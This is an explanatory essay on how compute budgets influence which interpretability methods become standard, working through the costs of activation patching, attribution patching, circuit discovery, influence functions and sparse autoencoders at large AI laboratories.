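# How compute budgets shape which interpretability methods become standard practice

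## What it costs to look inside a model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model does by examining its internal workings. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which an automatic training process sets. Engineers can't tell from reading the parameters why the model gives one answer and not another. Developers can test a model from outside by giving it inputs and recording its outputs. Interpretability researchers also record the intermediate results, alter some of them, and measure how the output changes.

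Methods for looking inside a model differ by many orders of magnitude in the compute they need. Some need little more than one run of the model on one piece of text. Others require researchers to train additional networks that together have more parameters than the model under study. Laboratories and universities have limited compute budgets, so compute is an obvious possible reason for choosing one method over another, though not the only one.

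### Layers, activations and passes

Most interpretability research concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which then goes through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the usual description, in which each layer has an attention module that mainly moves information between tokens and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) that transforms the information at each token. Both add their results to a running total that later layers use. The list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer is called an activation, and most interpretability methods work from activations.

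A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. A backward pass goes the other way and computes gradients, which measure how much a chosen quantity, such as the error in predicting the next token, would change if each activation or parameter changed slightly. Training repeats the two passes over a huge body of text and adjusts the parameters slightly each time. Analysts also use both passes. They run forward passes to collect activations or to see how altering an activation changes the output, and backward passes to estimate the effects of many alterations at once.

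The price of a pass is easy to work out. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted about two arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per parameter per token for a forward pass, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass costs about twice as much. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, sets out why: going back through a layer takes two matrix products, each as large as the forward one, to get the gradients for the activations and the gradients for the parameters. (An analyst who wants only the activation gradients can skip half of that work.) Two plus four makes six, and over a whole training run

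training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Epoch AI's database of AI models lists LLaMA-65B, which Meta released in 2023, with 65 billion parameters and about 1.4 trillion training tokens. The rule gives 6 × 6.5 × 10^10 × 1.4 × 10^12, or about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOPs, for training. An Nvidia H100 chip at 50% efficiency performs about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOPs in an hour, so training would take about 300,000 H100-hours. A forward pass over a 1,000-token document takes 1.3 × 10^14 FLOPs, or about a quarter of a second on the same chip.

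The rule is an approximation. Kaplan and colleagues left out a part of the attention compute that grows with the length of the text. It is negligible for short documents, but by their formula it equals the rest of the forward pass once the text has twelve times as many tokens as an activation has numbers. For an activation of 8,192 numbers, that is about 98,000 tokens, so long transcripts take noticeably more compute to analyse than the rule suggests. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its own methods, adds that only the active parameters should be counted for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. It also puts the typical efficiency of large training runs at 30–50%, which makes the H100-hour used here slightly generous.

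### Four kinds of cost

Looking inside a model takes more than compute, and some of the compute is needed before anyone has learned anything, to build a tool once for each model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), for example, announced a large public collection of sparse autoencoders (small networks that rewrite activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary) and related tools for the company's open Gemma 3 models. Building the collection meant training over 1 trillion parameters, while the ten models it covers have under 90 billion between them. The proportion is striking even though many of the tools are alternative versions of one another and no user needs them all.

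A method that needs no upfront compute can still need a lot for each query. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) presents HARP, a system that needs no training in advance but runs a language-model agent, with several tool calls, for every question. One query takes more compute than a pass through a sparse autoencoder, but far less than training one.

Which arrangement uses less compute depends on how often the tool will run. If a tool takes F units of compute to build and q per use, and a rival takes none to build but p per use, the tool breaks even after F / (p − q) uses. *Learn to Rank* (2026) gives such break-even points for a network that explains an image classifier's decisions. Training the network takes about 4.5 hours on four GPUs. It breaks even with the slowest of three rival methods after about 1,200 explanations, and with the fastest after about 19,000. For a version trained for two hours,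 those figures fall to about 530 and 8,500. A monitor that runs on every conversation might break even within minutes, but someone investigating a few dozen suspicious answers never would.

Reports of compute use also tend to omit one-off work. *Circuit Insights* (2025) lists the compute one method needs on a single Nvidia A100, an older chip: about 5 GPU-hours to run 24 million tokens through the model and save the results, then about 8 GPU-hours to analyse 1,000 dictionary entries. At that rate, the 16,000 or so entries for one layer would take about 130 GPU-hours. The method depends on dictionaries that Google DeepMind had already trained and released for free, and the list omits the compute used to train them.

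Looking inside a model also takes storage and engineering. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation has about 64 billion parameters by Kaplan and colleagues' formula. At two bytes per number, saving every layer's activation takes 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 petabytes for a billion tokens. Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes. Engineering work is harder to quantify, and no count of FLOPs includes it. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports that in circuit discovery, the search for the components that produce a given behaviour, each paper comes with its own code in its own format, so anyone who wants to combine one paper's search method with another's test has to write the connecting code.

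Researchers also have to read the results. Barez and colleagues note that detailed analysis takes researcher time as well as compute, makes experiments more complex and slows iteration. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the company's earlier tools, including sparse autoencoders, "don't speak for themselves". Language models can now do much of the reading by writing a description of each dictionary entry, but this takes compute, and people then have to check the descriptions. Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts review a random sample, for instance 5%. Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries of 262,000 entries for single layers. Five per cent of one dictionary is 13,100 descriptions, which would take a full-time reader more than five weeks at a minute each.

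### Measuring cost against the model

Whether a thousand H100-hours is a lot depends on the model and on who is paying. The analysis-to-training ratio, the compute spent analysing a model divided by the compute spent training it, adjusts for the model but not for who is paying. Suppose an analyst collects activations from T tokens of text, and the developer trained the model on D tokens. If the model has N parameters, the analysis takes 2NT floating-point operations and the training takes 6ND, so the ratio is T/(3D), which doesn't depend on the model's size. For a billion tokens of LLaMA-65B's activations, the ratio is 0.024%, or about 72 H100-hours of analysis compared with 300,000 of training.

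That covers only collecting the activations. Training a tool on them takes additional compute, and can take much more than collection does. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a sparse dictionary typically has more parameters than the layer it describes. They judged that training dictionaries for every part of a model would probably take a lot of compute relative to the original model, but could not say how much because nobody had publicly tried it.

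A low ratio also does not mean that everyone has enough compute to use a method. For a model that took 10^26 FLOPs to train, 1% of the training compute is over 550,000 H100-hours. The developer may accept that overhead, but most university groups have access to far less compute.

Cost elasticity is the percentage by which analysis cost rises when model size, or training compute, rises by 1%. For a model ten times the size, an elasticity of 0.5 means about 3.2 times the cost, an elasticity of 1 means ten times, and 1.5 means about 32 times. The elasticity differs depending on whether it is measured against model size or training compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best use of a growing training budget was to increase model size roughly as the 0.73 power of training compute. If developers do this, a method whose cost is proportional to model size has an elasticity of 0.73 in training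 compute, so its cost falls relative to the cost of training as models grow. Analysis cost grows faster than training cost only if its elasticity in training compute is above 1. In early 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still thought it unclear whether the elasticity for sparse dictionaries was above or below 1.

### What counts as standard practice

A method may be routine in developers' pre-release audits, in products, or in published research without being routine in all three.

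The best public record of audits is in the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models, which are long reports on how it tested them. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" several interpretability methods as practical tools. The later card for Claude Mythos Preview has a subsection headed "Recurring methods" and another on monitoring internal activations at large scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September, again has a section on white-box analyses, which examine a model's internals. The cards are good evidence that this work is routine at Anthropic, but they are not evidence about other companies.

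In a product, an interpretability method that runs on live traffic adds computation and delay to every reply. This favours probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect one chosen property.

In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues called sparse dictionary learning, the family that includes sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the most popular set of methods for breaking activations into parts without labelled examples. That December, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, to its knowledge the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentioned in passing that the team had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs". So a method can be popular in papers and free to download while a leading laboratory is moving its own researchers to other work.

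### The cost hypothesis and its ancestor

The cost hypothesis is that the compute a method needs strongly influences whether it becomes standard. Methods that need little compute become standard, and those that need a lot drop out as models grow, even when they are more faithful, meaning that their explanations better match the computation the model performs. Barez and colleagues describe such a trade-off. Probes are efficient and relatively robust but often give only a coarse understanding, while circuit discovery gives more detail but can need more compute than is practical for the largest models.

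The compute a method requires affects how people use it. Google DeepMind advised users who want to trace circuits to consider dictionaries of 16,000 entries instead of 262,000, because the compute needed can grow very large. It trained cross-layer transcoders, an elaborate relative of the sparse autoencoder, only for the two smallest Gemma 3 sizes. These are decisions about the scale at which to use a method, while the hypothesis is the larger claim that compute also determines which method people choose.

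The closest precedent for this argument is *The Hardware Lottery*, a 2020 essay by the computer scientist Sara Hooker. She uses the term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep neural networks. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but by her account the approach took three decades to win wide acceptance, largely because ordinary processors handled its matrix multiplications badly. Researchers then found that graphics chips, designed for games and film, handled them well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats; a year later another group solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. Hooker also argues that symbolic AI, which worked with explicit logical rules, owed part of its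 long dominance to software, because the programming languages LISP and Prolog handled logic easily and neural networks awkwardly.

The analogy with interpretability is loose in one respect. The ideas that lost out in Hooker's essay were a poor fit for the machines of their day, but most interpretability methods consist of the same matrix multiplications as the models, so they run well on today's chips. They differ mainly in how much computation they need. Hooker also argues that a breakthrough needs many things to go right together and that a single failure can prevent it. If so, a manageable compute requirement may be necessary for a method's success but far from sufficient, and a method that needs little compute but that nobody uses would not refute the cost hypothesis.

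### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that people drop a method because it isn't useful. The effects of usefulness and compute are often hard to separate. Barez and colleagues report that prompting a model often controls its behaviour better than intervening on its internals. Prompting also takes less compute, so its popularity fits both explanations.

Ease of use also matters. *nnterp* (2025) recounts that early researchers in the field wrote their own code to intercept activations, until libraries such as TransformerLens, released in 2022, took over the common operations. Such a library saves days of work but doesn't reduce the computation required. Access matters too. *eDIF* (2025), which describes a shared European service for interpretability research, notes that most open-source tools require researchers to host the model on their own machines. Outsiders cannot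 do this, whatever their budget, if the developer keeps the model's parameters secret.

Fashion is the hardest explanation to confirm. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that the label "mechanistic interpretability" has partly cultural origins, but this is weak evidence because it concerns a name rather than a choice of method. Fashion is still a possible explanation, because small fields can follow a few prominent groups for years.

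The explanations do predict different things.

| Explanation | Pattern to expect | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Use rises after the price falls, and fades as models get larger | Well-funded laboratories abandon tools they have already paid for |
| Usefulness | Use follows results on practical tasks | A method keeps its place after losing to simpler ones |
| Ease of use | Use jumps when a good library appears, at unchanged compute | Well-packaged methods lie idle |
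| Access | Use stops at the line between open and closed models, whatever their size | Outsiders who gain access still do not use the method |
| Fashion | Use spreads from prominent groups ahead of the evidence | Unconnected groups arrive at the same method independently |

Clean tests of whether cost shapes the choice of methods are rare. When a laboratory gives away a finished set of dictionaries, it removes almost all of the one-off cost for everyone else without changing how informative the dictionaries are. But the release also makes them easier to use, so a later rise in papers could be due to either the lower cost or the convenience. Google DeepMind's change of priorities is harder for the cost hypothesis to explain, since the company could plainly afford the tools, although it would have had to pay again for the next generation of models. Hooker admits the same difficulty in her own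 cases, since nobody can rerun history to see whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

Popularity also affects how much compute a method takes. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues, in reply to Hooker, that researchers can influence hardware as well as adapt to it, because writing algorithms for new designs early creates a market for them. Something similar probably happens with interpretability software, because engineers have the most reason to speed up methods that people already use. Finding that the common methods take little compute is therefore weak evidence that they became common for that reason. We would also need to know whether their compute requirements fell before or after their use spread.

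## Activation patching and its cheaper approximations

Activation patching replaces one of a model's internal activations with the activation from a different input and measures how the output changes. Zhang and Wang (2026) call it the gold standard for finding which parts of a model cause a behaviour in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. But it needs a separate run of the model for each part tested, and since 2023 researchers have done much of the searching with an estimate that needs far less compute. Activation patching is a good first test of the hypothesis that compute budgets shape which methods become standard, because researchers who avoid the exact method still say they trust it more.

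### Swapping one activation

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, includes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". This task, indirect object identification (IOI), is one of the most studied in the field. To find out how the model picks the name, an analyst also needs a second prompt that differs in a controlled way, such as one in which Mary gives the apple and the right answer is "John".

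The procedure takes three runs, which Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, call clean, corrupt and patch. The clean run processes the original prompt and the corrupt run processes the altered one, and the analyst saves the activations from both. The patch run processes the original prompt again, but the analyst overwrites the output of one component, say one attention head, with its value from the corrupt run. The later layers then compute as usual. If M is a score for the behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John", then

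effect of the component = M(patch run) − M(clean run).

A large drop means that the model depended on what the component normally supplies. Analysts can also patch the component's clean activation into the corrupt run to test whether it is enough to restore the right answer.

Activation patching gives causal evidence because the analyst changes one thing and holds the rest of the input fixed, as in a controlled experiment. Finding that a layer contains the name "Mary" wouldn't show that the model uses it there. Mueller and colleagues add that the swapped-in value is one the model produces on some input, which isn't true if the analyst adds random noise or sets the component to zero.

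The result still depends on the second prompt. If it contains a random name in place of "Mary", the experiment instead measures how the model gives the right name a higher probability than a random one. Later components may also compensate for a swap, so patching can understate the swapped component's normal effect.

### What exhaustive patching costs

Activation patching takes one forward pass to test each component. A model with 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP, has 80 × 65 = 5,200 components, so testing them all on one pair of prompts takes 5,200 forward passes. Each pass swaps one component's output at every token at once. Testing each position separately in a 128-token prompt raises the count to 665,600.

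How much compute this takes depends on how finely the analyst divides the model. In a model with 64 billion parameters, a forward pass over 128 tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^13 FLOPs. An H100 would run the 5,200 passes for a coarse division in under three minutes and the 665,600 passes for a fine one in about six hours. A study that averages over 100 prompt pairs would need about five H100-hours for the coarse division and 600 for the fine one.

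Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each one separately would take about 215,000 H100-hours for a single prompt pair, or about 70% of the compute used to train LLaMA-65B. Reusing the computation from the layers before each patch would save only about half. The total rises with model size because larger models have more components and each pass takes more compute.

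### Estimating every patch at once

Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects from the gradients of M. Suppose a component's activation is a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one. A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with its tangent, gives

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a),

where ∇M(a) is the gradient and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Two forward passes, one for each prompt, supply a and a′, and one backward pass on the clean prompt supplies the gradient. All components share these three passes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that the remaining step is one line of code.

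A backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes, so the whole estimate costs about four. For the 80-layer model, that is 1,300 times less than the coarse search and about 166,000 times less than the fine one. (Attribution graphs, which trace influences between dictionary entries, use a related gradient calculation.)

The tangent is accurate only if M keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from a to a′. Kramár and colleagues identified two common ways this condition fails, and both can make an important component look unimportant.

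The first is saturation. An attention head turns scores for earlier tokens into weights that add up to 1. When one token already has almost all the weight, a slight change in the scores barely changes the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. But swapping the full activation may still shift the head's attention to a different token.

The other problem is cancellation. A component may affect the output directly and also, through later components, in the opposite direction. If the two effects are +10 and −9, the true total is +1, but overestimating the size of the second effect by only 10% gives +0.1.

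AtP*, the variant from Kramár and colleagues, fixes both problems with extra computation. To handle saturation, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after them, which takes less than two extra forward passes. To handle cancellation, it runs one backward pass per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

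*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) took another approach to vanishing gradients. Its method, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients. It averages the gradients calculated at several blends of the two prompts, and five blends were enough in practice.

| Method, for one prompt pair in the 80-layer model | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Exact patching, each component at each of 128 positions | 665,600 |
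| Exact patching, each component at all positions together | 5,200 |
| AtP* | up to about 166, or about half if the backward passes share results |
| EAP-IG with five blends | about 17 |
| Attribution patching | 4 |

Even AtP* needs far less compute than exact patching in this example. Both AtP* and plain attribution patching were tested against exact patching on Pythia, a family of open research models, at sizes up to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the most important components with less total compute than every other shortcut tested except AtP*, which improved on it further. The tests measured whether the methods ranked the right components highest, but not whether they estimated the size of the effects accurately.

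### How large the errors are

Attribution patching can badly misestimate the size of an effect. Zhang and Wang measured its average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects in each task, as a share of the range of true effects. For IOI, the error was 18% in GPT-2 and 20% in Llama-3.1-8B. For factual recall in Gemma-2-9B, it was 61%. One head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching.

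Zhang and Wang also disagree with Kramár and colleagues about what causes the approximation's error. In their measurements, most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the swap, and the curvature at the component predicted almost none of it. A correction based on that local curvature was worse than no correction. This is reason to doubt that local corrections are enough, but Zhang and Wang did not test AtP* directly. They left it out of their main comparison because it divides the model differently.

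Their correction adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which captures how the gradient changes during the swap. In Llama-3.1-8B, a version with five steps cut the IOI error from 20% to 3.5%. On Gemma's factual task, it reduced the error only from 61% to 57%. The main alternative, integrated gradients computed separately for each head, would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task on models of 8 billion parameters or more.

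Both corrections need at least one backward pass for each head they correct, while an exact patch needs one forward pass. Patching single heads exactly should therefore take less compute than correcting their estimates. Saving compute is a good reason to use the plain estimate, but a poor reason to replace exact patching with an elaborate correction.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch 256 neurons per layer exactly and use some of them as a sample of the errors in attribution patching's estimates. Many errors on the same prompt have the same sign, so shifting all the other estimates by the sample's median error makes them more accurate. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with spending the same time on exact patches of the highest-ranked neurons.

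The method also worked on Qwen3-32B, where 256 neurons are only 1% of a layer. The remaining error was about 1% of the total true effect, and each layer took 3.5 to 6.5 seconds to compute. For subject–verb agreement in Gemma, however, exact patches of just 32 neurons reached a 1% error and took a third as long.

### Searching for whole circuits

Researchers usually want a whole circuit, including the connections between components, rather than only a ranking of the components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, which automates the search with exact patching. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, patching one connection at a time and deleting those whose effect falls below a threshold.

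A model has far more connections than components. The 80-layer model has about 13 million pairs of components where one can feed the other. ACDC skips everything upstream of what it has already deleted, but it may still need a huge number of forward passes, and it must run most of them in sequence. In the experiments in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), ACDC often took hours to find one circuit.

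Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the gradient estimate to connections. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), this reduces the number of passes from one per connection to a small constant. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared EAP with ACDC, on which Conmy was also the lead author, using three tasks whose circuits had already been worked out by hand. EAP was better at telling the connections in those circuits from the rest on two tasks, and a version of ACDC did better on the third.

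EAP outperformed ACDC even though its estimates were poor. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found an R² of only 0.27 between the estimated and exact effects, and the estimates tended to be about twice the exact values. EAP may have done better partly because choosing a circuit only requires the important connections to rank near the top. ACDC also uses its exact measurements in a greedy search, where an early deletion affects everything that follows. And as Syed and colleagues acknowledge, the circuits that people found by hand are an imperfect standard for judging either method.

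Later comparisons also favour methods that don't patch each connection. In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues found that gradient estimates and mask optimisation did best at locating circuits. Mask optimisation uses gradient descent to learn which connections can be removed from a model. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), which presents one such method, reports that ACDC improved with more examples but became too slow to be practical. With 100,000 examples, Edge Pruning was the fastest and most faithful method.

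Exact measurement doesn't guarantee a unique circuit either. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for the same copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Repeated searches under the same conditions returned different connections. Yet the circuits were largely interchangeable, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance.

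The exact search lost out partly because it was slow, but also because methods that use less compute often performed as well or better at the level of whole circuits. However, *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) warns that EAP can miss important interactions between components, because its linear estimate treats each effect separately.

### Leaving out the interventions

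Sparse autoencoders make the search even harder because their dictionaries are large. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which searches without intervening on the model. It records activations during ordinary forward passes, then uses linear regression to predict each component's activity from that of earlier components, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. The connections with nonzero coefficients form the circuit.

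On 17 test cases with known circuits, CircuitLasso got an average of 3.16 connections wrong, against 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. It took 16 seconds per case on one A100, while EAP-IG took 49 and EAP 34. The difference in speed was larger for dictionary entries. CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to select the entries in Gemma-2-9B relevant to a task about predicting people's professions, while an intervention-based method called SHIFT took 908. Neither figure includes the time people spent reading the entries to decide which ones encoded gender.

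CircuitLasso gives up the controlled experiment, so it may link two entries that rise and fall together even though neither influences the other. Yin and colleagues found a link between an entry for words ending in "-self" and one for hunger and thirst, which they attribute to words that happen to occur together in the training data. They advise against reading the coefficients as exact causal effects. To check the circuits, they removed entries from the model and measured how its predictions changed, so they still intervened, but only at the end and on a much smaller set of candidates.

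### What remains of exact patching

Many researchers give compute as their reason for not using exact patching. Two papers from 2026, *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, on editing a model's knowledge, and *Wired for Overconfidence*, on why models overstate their confidence, both call activation patching "faithful but computationally expensive" and use EAP-IG instead. This supports the hypothesis that compute limits drive the choice of method. But the surrounding sentences are also almost identical, which suggests that people repeat the argument without working out how much compute exact patching would need on their own model.

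Exact patching is still used, however. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking components with attribution patching, then patching the top ones exactly, a step they call verification. In the 80-layer example, verifying the top 1,000 candidates takes 1,000 forward passes rather than 665,600. Verification reveals components whose effects were overestimated, but not those whose effects were missed. To check for these, they suggest patching random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

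Syed and colleagues likewise recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on what is left, after finding that the combination did better than EAP alone. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) followed this order on a non-transformer model. The team used EAP to find the smallest set of connections that kept 85% accuracy, then pruned it further with ACDC. The final circuit scored 88% on new prompts. The team hoped to drop ACDC in later work.

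Researchers also use exact patching to evaluate circuits. Mueller and colleagues score a circuit by replacing everything outside it with activations from the altered prompt and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. They do this at ten circuit sizes, which takes a handful of passes per prompt regardless of how many connections the model has. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour in tests of this kind.

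The choice of method therefore depends largely on how many things researchers need to test. Exact patching is still common for whole layers and short prompts, where Kramár and colleagues say compute isn't a problem, and ACDC is still used on small models. For neurons and connections in large models, researchers estimate effects first and measure them later, if at all. The measurement step takes comparatively little compute, so a limited compute budget is a weak reason to skip it.

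### Two comparisons: Shapley values and retraining

Older explanation methods also needed approximations to save compute. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a model's prediction among its input features. A feature's share is the average difference it makes when added to every possible subset of the others. With 30 features there are about a billion subsets, so most software estimates the shares from a small sample of them, which introduces some error.

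In 2018 Scott Lundberg, Gabriel Erion and Su-In Lee published TreeSHAP, which calculates Shapley values exactly for decision trees. A path through a tree depends only on the features it tests, so the algorithm can track all the subsets of features together as it moves down the branches. The work per leaf grows with the square of the tree's depth instead of doubling with each feature. For a tree of depth six and 30 features, that means a factor of 36 rather than about a billion. Users still have to decide what it means for a feature to be absent, but once they have, the calculation has no approximation error.

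TreeSHAP soon became a built-in option in XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular libraries for tree models. Its spread fits the hypothesis that compute budgets shape which methods become standard, although it must have helped that people could turn it on with one setting in software they already used. Transformers have no comparable structure that would allow an exact shortcut, so attribution patching has to approximate.

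Tracing a behaviour to training data is a harder case. The direct test is to remove a document, retrain the model and see what changes. For LLaMA-65B, that would take about 300,000 H100-hours per document. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to modern neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

change in loss on a query ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document),

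where n is the number of training examples, the two gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a model with a billion parameters, H would have 10^18 entries, so the method needs a further approximation of H. With one, Roger Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions in 2023 to language models of up to 52 billion parameters.

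Juhan Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that influence functions in neural networks are often a poor approximation of retraining without a given document. They are closer to predicting what happens if training continues from the current model with less weight on that document, while other predictions stay roughly the same. Researchers still test such estimates by retraining small models many times on different subsets of the data. With a large language model, they can't verify the top 1,000 candidates as Kramár and colleagues do, because each check would take another full training run.

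## Sparse autoencoders at the large laboratories

Activation patching tests the parts that a model already has, such as attention heads and neurons. Many of these parts are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of new parts to study, called latents, and researchers hope that each one corresponds to a single concept. An SAE takes a lot of compute to train but very little to use afterwards, while patching needs no preparation but takes compute for every test.

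Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all trained SAEs on a large scale in 2024. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from research on improving SAEs. Its main reasons were not about compute, although the move is what one would expect if compute budgets decided which methods survive.

### How training works

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) starts from two hypotheses. The first is that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of its activations. The second, called superposition, is that a model can represent many more concepts than there are numbers in an activation by using directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other. This works only if few concepts are active at once. For example, a model probably doesn't need its concept of relativity to answer a question about omelettes.

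An SAE has two layers. The encoder multiplies an activation x by a matrix, adds a bias and sets any negative results to zero, which gives a value fᵢ for each latent. The decoder multiplies each value by that latent's direction dᵢ and adds up the results, plus a bias b, to get a reconstruction x̂:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Training adjusts both layers to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without the length ‖dᵢ‖ in the penalty, the network could reduce the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match. Training doesn't specify which concepts the latents should represent. Afterward, researchers or a language model read the passages that activate each latent and write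 a label for it.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how active its latents should be. At OpenAI, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoided this with the TopK encoder, which keeps only the k largest values and needs no penalty. Google DeepMind's JumpReLU encoder gives each latent a threshold, sets values below it to zero, and penalises the number of active latents rather than their size. The basic design has changed little since, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same encoder and decoder.

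### Why dictionaries are so large

Small dictionaries miss rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. Some concepts, including a group related to earthquakes, appeared only in the larger dictionaries. Claude could name every London borough when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary.

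Whether a concept had its own latent depended on how often it appeared in the training text. The threshold frequency was roughly one over the number of working latents, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. The training text may have to grow in proportion, and compute would then grow with the square of the dictionary's size. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set of features. They expected that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model, and wrote that "this won't be tenable".

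The large laboratories still had an argument for using the compute to train a dictionary once. Each probe needs its own labelled examples, whereas a trained dictionary supplies millions of directions, including some for concepts nobody thought to look for. A single well-chosen prompt is often enough to find the relevant direction.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Templeton and colleagues studied only the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. They used the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, partly because it is smaller than an MLP's hidden layer, so training a sparse autoencoder on it takes less compute. On a typical token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

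Larger dictionaries had a larger share of dead latents, which never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens and so were useless. The share was 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and about 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million of its 34 million latents active.

A month later, Gao and colleagues published a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens of activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of the latents were dead, compared with up to 90% in tests without countermeasures. To keep latents alive, Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones had missed.

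OpenAI has not published GPT-4's dimensions, so any compute figure is only a rough estimate. If GPT-4's activations had 12,288 numbers, like GPT-3's, the dictionary would have about 400 billion parameters. Training it on a single layer would take up to 10^23 FLOPs, or 55,000 H100-hours, though software that skips inactive latents would reduce this. The upper figure is about 0.5% of the 2 × 10^25 FLOPs that Epoch AI estimates for training GPT-4.

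To measure how much information the SAE lost, Gao and colleagues replaced the layer's activations in GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions and ran the rest of the model on them. GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Almost any reconstruction scores well on that measure, because zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions.

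*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still found the problem in a similar test of nine open models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. The reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats, which means that perplexity, roughly the number of next tokens a model's prediction is spread across, rose by 8% to 27%. Handling one dominant direction separately cut the added loss by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by 11% or less in the other eight models.

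### The compute behind Gemma Scope

Both of these dictionaries were trained on proprietary models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Gemma Scope* that the high cost of training a full set of sparse autoencoders was limiting research outside industry. Google DeepMind therefore trained a set and released it for free. It covers three places in every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, as well as a few layers of the 27B version.

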